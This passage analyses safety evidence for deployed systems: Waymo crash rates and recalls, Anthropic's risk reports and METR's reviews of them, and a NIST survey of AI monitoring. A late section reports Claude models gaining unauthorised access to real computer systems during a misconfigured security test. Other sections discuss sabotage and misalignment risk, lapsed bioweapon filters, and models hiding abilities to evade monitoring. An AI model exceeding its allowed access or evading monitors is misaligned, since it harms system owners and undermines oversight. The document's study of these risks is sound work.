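Even complete reports would not give a rate of harm, because they do not record how often hospitals used each device. They also depend on someone linking the harm to the software. A doctor who finds a tumour a year after an AI tool passed the scan as normal may never learn that the tool was involved. A gradual loss of calibration, like the one on Kopanitsa's wards, involves no single event that anyone would think to report.

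## Safety records from driverless cars

Driverless cars produce clearer safety records than hospital prediction tools, because the operator knows how many miles the cars have driven and a crash is harder to overlook than a missed tumour. Analysts can divide crashes by miles and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. Unlike simulated collision scores, this rate counts actual harm. But the worst harms are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to produce enough evidence about them.

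### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars must travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the fleet must drive so far without a death that this chance would be only 5%:

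m = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this requires 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. A fleet can also fail the test despite being much safer than human drivers. At half the human death rate, it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none.

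Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a difference in deaths. The national death rate also covers rural highways, where these taxis don't drive. If the death rate for human drivers on city streets were half the national rate, the required distance would double.

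Comparing rates of less severe harms takes far fewer miles. Human drivers are involved in an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, so 800,000 driverless miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's staff publish a running comparison with human drivers. The expected numbers below are how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published differences and percentages.

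| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Chance alone cannot explain these gaps. Even for serious injuries, with only three crashes, the 95% range is about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, a reduction of 85% to 99%. However, Waymo takes severity from police reports and leaves a crash out of this row until it has the report, so the count could still rise.

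The benchmark is harder to get right than the count. It comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's taxis use, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts then adjust it for where the taxis drive. If human drivers had six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, a fleet that drove three-quarters of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs would have a benchmark of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. The analysts also adjust for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 32% lower, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

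The analysts count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing the number of taxis that crashed with the number of crashes by human drivers would make the taxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles, with 64 crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. That rate was 68% lower than for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's own figure is almost exactly the same.

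The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo's analysts found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco results can be correct, because IIHS's figure includes minor crashes. But the 90% figure depends heavily on how the human benchmark was adjusted. The benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the benchmark for Phoenix. Even if the true human rate were half the San Francisco benchmark, the reduction would still be 80%.

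Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. A study of 25.3 million miles partly addresses this by comparing insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest generation of cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also have reservations because the taxis travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's analysts cannot adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if the taxis do an unusually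 large share of their driving then, the comparison is unfair to them.

IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government. However, the mix would stay the same if a company's crashes of every type doubled.

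### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix and Miami. Rides on city streets continued (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

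Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already fixed this with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. The filing for the freeway recall lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

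These events could not have changed the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because the comparison excludes freeways and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not add to the crash count. A taxi service can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a hazard that could kill a road worker at any time. The average would reveal such a hazard only after people were hurt, and even several injuries would be hard to notice among 183 crashes.

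Eleven incidents without a collision are too few to show that the hazard is small. If the incidents were independent, the true chance of a collision in each could be as high as 24% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The hazard had appeared before November. In the spring, 13 Waymo taxis entered freeway work zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. Six drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The company's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on 20 April, nine days after the first and one day after the other five. It met about the Bay Area entries on 19 May. Both times it restricted freeway driving. Engineers began installing new software on 16 June, and freeway driving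 resumed from 25 June.

The recurrence in the autumn shows how hard it is to tell whether a repair has worked. The number of closures encountered is a better measure of exposure than miles driven, because a car can drive thousands of freeway miles without meeting a closed lane. By the same formula as for deaths, a car must meet about 300 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that it enters fewer than one in 100. The closures must also vary in layout, since the failures in Phoenix involved signs and those in the Bay Area involved cones.

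### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, deals with hazards like this through safety performance indicators. The developer writes a safety case, the structured argument described earlier, and attaches a measurement and a threshold to each of its claims. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer supported, and the developer must correct the product or revise the argument. Ordinary performance figures, such as average passenger waiting time, are not safety performance indicators because no safety claim depends on them.

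Suppose a fleet's operator claims in its safety case that the cars enter closed freeway lanes at most once per million freeway miles, and the fleet drives 250,000 freeway miles a week. At exactly that maximum rate, the fleet would have at least one entry in 22% of weeks and two or more in about 3%. An alarm triggered by two or more entries in a week would give one or two false alarms a year. An operator who wanted to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm could use a betting test instead.

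This calculation assumes that entries occur independently, but 12 of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days. All the cars run similar software, so a confusing closure that traps one car is likely to trap the next, whereas human drivers differ from one another. An operator should therefore count closures as well as cars, and should warn the rest of the fleet within minutes of the first entry, because a weekly total would arrive far too late.

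In an earlier recall, an indicator of this kind led engineers to a fault before anyone was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out. Staff found the first known case, from 22 September 2025, through routine fleet monitoring. In October, engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses and found the cause. The software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and a recent update had changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, it sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and made the car drive on.

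The company decided on a correction on 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. Twelve of the cases led to traffic citations but none led to a collision, so a monitor based on crashes would not have detected the problem. Even with the indicator, for eight weeks at least some school buses encountered cars running the faulty software, and the last citation came while the correction was still reaching the fleet.

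Operators can only set thresholds for hazards they have thought of. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. A safety case without a claim about floods would have had no indicator for this hazard, so field staff also need a way to report strange behaviour that fits no existing category.

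### Whether near misses predict crashes

A closed-lane indicator covers one hazard. Hard braking and near misses are more general leading indicators, meaning measurements that should change before the crash rate does. They are attractive because they happen much more often than crashes. If a fleet has one injury crash and 1,000 episodes of hard braking per million miles, a 20% rise in braking would be clear within a million miles, while detecting a 20% rise in crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles.

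Evidence from human drivers links near-crashes and hard braking to crashes. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo and colleagues, 2010) used the 100-Car recordings, which include about 70 crashes and 760 near-crashes. Crashes and near-crashes tended to rise and fall together, but near-crash data underestimated how much factors such as distraction raised the risk of a crash. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), by researchers at Google, compared hard braking recorded by phones and cars with police-reported crashes on stretches of road in California and Virginia. Stretches with more hard braking had more crashes, even after allowing for differences such as road type and slope.

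The Google result helps a road authority find dangerous junctions, but it doesn't show that a driverless car that brakes hard more often is more dangerous. Suppose new software reacts earlier to pedestrians, doubling the number of hard stops and halving the number of crashes. The car's hard-braking rate would then make it look more dangerous, even though it had become safer. A car could also look safer than it is, since it won't brake for a closed lane it fails to notice.

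Waymo's figures allow a rough test of the assumption that less serious crashes predict serious ones at the same ratio as for human drivers. In the human benchmark, 58 of 1,024 injury crashes, or 5.7%, involve a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have included about ten serious ones, but there were only three. If ten were the right expectation, the chance of three or fewer would be about 1%. The injury rate correctly ranked the taxis as safer than human drivers, but the human ratio overestimated their serious crashes about threefold. The comparison is inexact because the two benchmark figures also differ in their correction for unreported crashes.

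One reason for the difference may be that the taxis have different kinds of crashes from human drivers. Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected for human drivers, but nearly half of Waymo's. Waymo's taxis had 15 crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected for human drivers. These figures include every crash regardless of fault, so they do not show how often the taxi was the vehicle in front.

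A better test would compare an indicator with later crashes within the driverless fleet, for example across cities. Waymo has only five cities with enough miles to compare, with from about seven to 58 injury crashes in each. With five points, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing software versions would give more points, but fewer crashes for each. An operator can instead compare small areas or individual weeks, provided the analysis allows for differences in traffic. Until someone has done this for a particular fleet, a fall in hard braking is little evidence that the cars have become safer, though it is a reason to look at the recordings.

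### Old evidence after a software update

Waymo pools the miles from all software versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. The company argues that recent versions account for most of the miles, since the fleet has grown so fast. The record covered 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and more than a third of its current miles were added in the first half of 2026.

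A pooled rate can hide a recent change. If there had been 0.50 injury crashes per million miles until the end of 2025 and 0.96 afterwards, the overall rate would be 0.67, the same as Waymo reports, even though the risk had nearly doubled. There is no sign that this happened, and even 0.96 would be 75% below the human benchmark. But anyone using the record to judge the current software should look at recent months separately.

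Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be the opposite mistake. Most updates leave most of the software's behaviour as it was, and with frequent updates no version would ever accumulate enough miles. Bayesian methods offer a compromise, in which old miles count for less than new ones. If the old software had K crashes in M million miles, and the new software has had k in m million miles, a common estimate of the current rate is

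(w × K + k) / (w × M + m)

where w is the weight of the old evidence, from 0 (discard it) to 1 (treat it as new). Suppose the old software had 180 crashes in 270 million miles, and the new software has had eight in its first five million. This is a worrying start, because at the old rate the chance of eight or more would be only about 2%. The estimates are as follows:

| Weight of old miles | Estimated crashes per million miles |
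|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 1.27 |
| 0 | 1.60 |

The eight new crashes barely change the estimate if the old version's miles get full weight, but nearly double it if those miles get a weight of 0.01. The operator has to justify the weight before seeing the new crashes, for example by running both versions on the same recorded drives and measuring how often they act differently.

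Another approach lets the new data influence the weight given to the old record. The operator might start with a 90% probability that the old rate still applies and a 10% probability that the update changed it, in which case the new rate is drawn from a wide distribution (here, an exponential with the old rate as its mean). After the eight crashes, the probability of a change rises to 19%, and the estimated rate is about 0.8. If crashes continued at this pace, the probability of a change would approach 100%, and the old record would have almost no influence on the estimate.

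Insurers face the same problem when a fleet moves to new roads or a new city. They use credibility weighting, which combines a fleet's own claims with a broader average and gives the fleet's claims more weight as they accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this idea to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. A move from city streets to freeways would justify giving the old miles little weight, because speeds, road layouts and typical crashes differ.

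The weight that old evidence deserves after a software update depends on the claim about the car. The 2025 update led cars to pass stopped school buses but caused no collisions, so the old crash rate could have remained a good guide to the new one even though the old evidence about buses had become useless. An operator could therefore keep most of the crash record after an update but start again from zero for any behaviour that the changed code might affect. Those behaviours are hard to identify when components interact, as they did here. The engineers had changed how the software predicted other road users, but the failure appeared in an existing rule about giving way.

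## Developers' periodic risk reports and their outside reviews

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, worry mainly about catastrophes that have not happened, such as a model helping someone to release a biological weapon. They therefore have no rate to report like Waymo's crashes per mile. Some publish long assessments of their own risk instead. As evidence, these resemble doctors' case reports on single patients, because they are detailed and there are only a few of them, but here each developer is writing about itself.

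### From testing models to assessing companies

Developers usually test each new model before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. The card describes one model at about the time of its release, so it cannot include a safeguard failure that happens six months later. It also does not cover a model that only the company's own staff use, even if that model writes much of the company's code.

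Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved towards assessing everything it runs. Its pilot report in summer 2025 covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave an unredacted draft to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed that October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally.

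The February report rates four risks in words. It rates the risk of sabotage by AI models "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that a model helps individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The risk from novel chemical or biological weapons is "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from automated research is "very low". This last risk is that AI systems could do research themselves and advance a field, especially AI, so quickly that they upset the balance of power or create further dangers.

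### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.0 introduced the reports in February, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Each report covers all models available to the public on its coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either from automated research or from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers would reject).

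A report must explain how the company chose the threats, present evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, and describe the safeguards. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also review its conduct since the last report, including changed or lapsed safeguards and missed safety goals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report. If the argument depends heavily on other developers posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve it too.

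Between reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. The 30 days start when it makes that determination, not when its staff start using the model.

Anthropic may redact a public report for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It must note each redaction and try to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

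Anthropic must get an outside review only if its report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives have already approved the report, so a reviewer can criticise the decision but not delay it.

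A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It can do so by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which the company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Progress compounds, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

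The company's own estimate of its pace therefore decides whether anyone outside has to check that estimate.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, and concluded that the risk of the model automating dangerous research anywhere was very low. Because the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

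METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The lowest answer the 16 employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether they had all privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR warned that employees might feel pressured to give reassuring answers in these conversations, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Selective follow-up also corrects mistakes in only one direction, because nobody contacts employees who chose the lowest answer after misreading the question.

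Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to rule a danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

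A deeper objection is that, even if every employee was right, ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. Progress might speed up enormously if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also not argued explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating any important field of science. Without such evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the report. So the conclusion was probably right, but some of the evidence for it appeared only after Anthropic had committed itself.

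The review led to one correction. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR said this counted a missing response as a negative one. It wrote a second version of its review to match the corrected text it expected from Anthropic, which would say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. The second version drops a minor issue and the complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but keeps the objections to the reasoning.

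METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "below 1%". It also suggested tracking leading indicators such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on AI research.

### Progress at double speed

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. By then the question had changed from whether a model could replace a junior researcher to how much AI was speeding up the whole company. In the public text, Anthropic put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration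 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was just below its own threshold of 2, but the public wording left out how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

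On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study of how fast the company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Over 11 weeks, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The table compares the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

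| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a doubling. The 95% interval accounts for noise within one analysis, but the choice of analysis affects the estimate more, and at one extreme there is hardly any acceleration. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being understated or its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

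*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. On that estimate, a company now moving at 1.9 times its old speed would move at about 1.2 times that speed without the extra help from AI. The 80% is a guess, and other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

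Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as the company developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than the evidence, because the benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks with clear answers, and a model can improve quickly at those but slowly at open-ended work.

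According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), progress in public models alone could be read as a single jump in 2026 with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that reading no longer works once unreleased models are included. An outsider who assessed only released models could therefore have missed the acceleration, which is a practical reason to assess companies.

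Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded from the study that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, and the policy accepts either basis. The next risk report will therefore presumably need an outside review if it is significantly redacted.

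### How much progress one report has to cover

Whether a report every three to six months is frequent enough depends on how much the systems change between reports. If AI development doubles in speed, six months bring as much progress as twelve did before.

The reporting lag makes this worse. A report may be 30 days out of date when it appears and may have to serve for another six months, so just before the next one, readers may be relying on information that is seven months old. If progress doubles in speed, those seven months contain as much progress as 14 did before. Halving the interval to three months would still leave readers up to eight months behind at the old speed, because the one-month lag stays the same ((3 + 1) × 2 = 8). To bring that back to seven, the interval would have to shrink to two and a half months.

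Outside review adds further delay. METR published its review of the August report's automated research section 12 weeks after the report appeared and 16 weeks after its coverage date. It finished its review of the February report on 27 April, more than seven weeks after starting. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review applied to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz judges the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equivalent to several release cycles.

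The danger is that a company's models will pass an important threshold between two reports. If the company cannot tell in advance where the threshold lies, doubling the pace of progress makes this about twice as likely in a given interval. Risk does not necessarily double, though, because better safeguards can offset greater capability, and many improvements do not affect whether a model could, for example, help build a weapon.

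More frequent reports would also have drawbacks. The August report is 186 pages long, and METR's study took 11 weeks. If such reports came out every ten weeks, a study that long would finish after the next report was published. A short update every few weeks and a full report twice a year might work better, provided the updates cover internal models.

Developers could also tie reports to progress instead of the calendar. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of running new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, tests would come about every ten months. At 81-fold growth, they would come about every five months, with no change to the rule.

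However, a single index can miss important progress. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that was only 1.5 points ahead of the public Mythos 5 on AECI, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A trigger based on AECI would have largely missed the change most relevant to automated research. A better rule would use several measures and require an update when any of them rises enough.

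### Other developers and the EU's code

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published frameworks have put less emphasis on scheduled reporting. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company assesses each new frontier model that it plans to deploy, and an internal advisory group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, which addresses the same gap as Anthropic's coverage of internal models. Neither version commits the company to publishing a report on all its systems at fixed intervals.

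The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to assess risk continuously throughout a model's life. They run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by measures such as time, training compute or number of users. They carry out full assessments less often.

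After releasing a model, developers must gather evidence from its use, such as user feedback, incident reports and the results of bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). They must also give independent evaluators access to their most capable models. If this evidence undermines the case that the risk is acceptable, they must update the model's safety report. They must update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if nothing relevant has changed.

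The code and Anthropic's policy share an outer limit of six months, so the cadence argument applies to both. Under the code, the full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. Anthropic publishes far more, but its policy does not require a regulator to accept its conclusions. The code organises reports by model, so it does not by itself produce an overall assessment of a company.

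Outside evaluators have begun to compare companies directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment, covering 16 February to 16 March, of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally. Because one assessor covered all four companies over the same period, differences between them are easier to interpret than they would be in four separate reports with different definitions and dates. Repeating the exercise would show whether the risk is rising across the industry.

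### How far to trust the reports

A company that assesses itself has reasons to report low risk, especially when a worse result could delay a product. But it also knows far more than any outsider, and a report written without its information would miss most internal models. It is therefore useful to ask how much freedom and information its reviewers have.

Reviewers' freedom has varied with the job:

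| Work by METR in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of automated research in the February report | The report, non-public material and METR's own tests | Could veto publication and redact |
| Summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Company data, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
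| Review of misalignment in the August report, October | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication and redact |
| Study of AI research, November | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information |

Anthropic made no redactions to the February review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company did not redact the October review either. But a right of veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, so the November terms were an improvement. Under those terms, METR controlled the study's methods and conclusions, took no payment for it and could disclose that redactions had occurred.

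METR got better access in return for publishing less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This concern is serious, because publishing the details might speed up the race that the study was meant to measure. But readers have to take the most important part of the assessment on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access could test whether other experts reach the same conclusion while the evidence stays confidential.

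In Anthropic's favour, its August report contains facts that outsiders would probably never have discovered. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of periodic risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it did not have to, though he notes that his view assumes the company did not leave out the worst.

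The same disclosure shows how a candid report can be wrong. When Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" in February, the filters had been off for those conversations for about nine months. The company had not noticed, so it could not have included the gap in the February report. A reviewer who checked only the reasoning would have missed it too. Finding it would have required testing whether the filters were running.

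A second failure came to light that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which it had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking a security test without their usual safeguards, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic found the incidents only in a retrospective review after events at OpenAI, and asks whether the company would notice other misbehaviour. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, only after its monitoring had failed. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports.

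Verbal ratings are also hard to compare over time. "Low" could mean twice or a hundred times the risk of "very low". The February report uses both terms for automated research, "very low" in its summary table and "low for the time being" in the argument that METR reviewed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the August rating as staying at "low", which would be a rise if the baseline is the "very low" in February's table.

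A developer could publish probabilities for events that will be settled before its next report. It might give a 20% chance that another safeguard turns out to have been off for more than a week, or a 60% chance that the best internal model gains at least nine points on AECI. After a few years, outsiders could compare these forecasts with what happened and learn whether the company tends to underestimate its problems. A developer that put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% instead of "low" would still be relying on judgement, and nobody could check the calibration of that estimate because such an event has never happened.

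## Surveys of monitoring practice and counts of incidents

Risk reports come from a few large developers, but far more organisations run AI systems they did not build. To learn how people monitor such systems, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4).

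About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in the workshops. One had 33 federal attendees, another had 26 invited outside experts, and the largest had 157 people from a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250.

Rao and colleagues drafted a set of monitoring categories from the first 23 papers, partly using three language models. At the largest workshop, attendees proposed their own categories before they saw the draft, then criticised it. Two reviewers sorted all the workshop comments into the revised categories and marked those describing a gap, a barrier or an open question. The team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, chat logs and shared documents.

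| Category | Example of what to monitor | Specific gaps and barriers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether a model has become stale | 5 |
| Operations | How long the system is out of service | 2 |
| Human factors | How well people and the system work together over time | 6 |
| Security | Whether a model hides its abilities to evade monitoring | 1 |
| Compliance | Whether people keep to the acceptable-use policy | 2 |
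| Large-scale impacts | Side effects on people outside the system | 3 |

Operations and compliance received less attention than the other categories in both the workshops and the papers. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while security made up a larger share of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. The single entry for security is misleading because Rao and colleagues list problems such as reporting vulnerabilities separately, as applying to every category.

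### What practitioners find hard

Many attendees did not know what to measure or which tools to trust. One asked whether anybody had assessed the monitoring products on sale. Even with a good tool, an operator needs a baseline, a threshold for action and some correct answers to compare with the system's outputs, and attendees reported problems with all three. Another attendee complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. The betting tests described earlier account for that uncertainty, but the operator still has to choose a tolerable risk and pay for labels.

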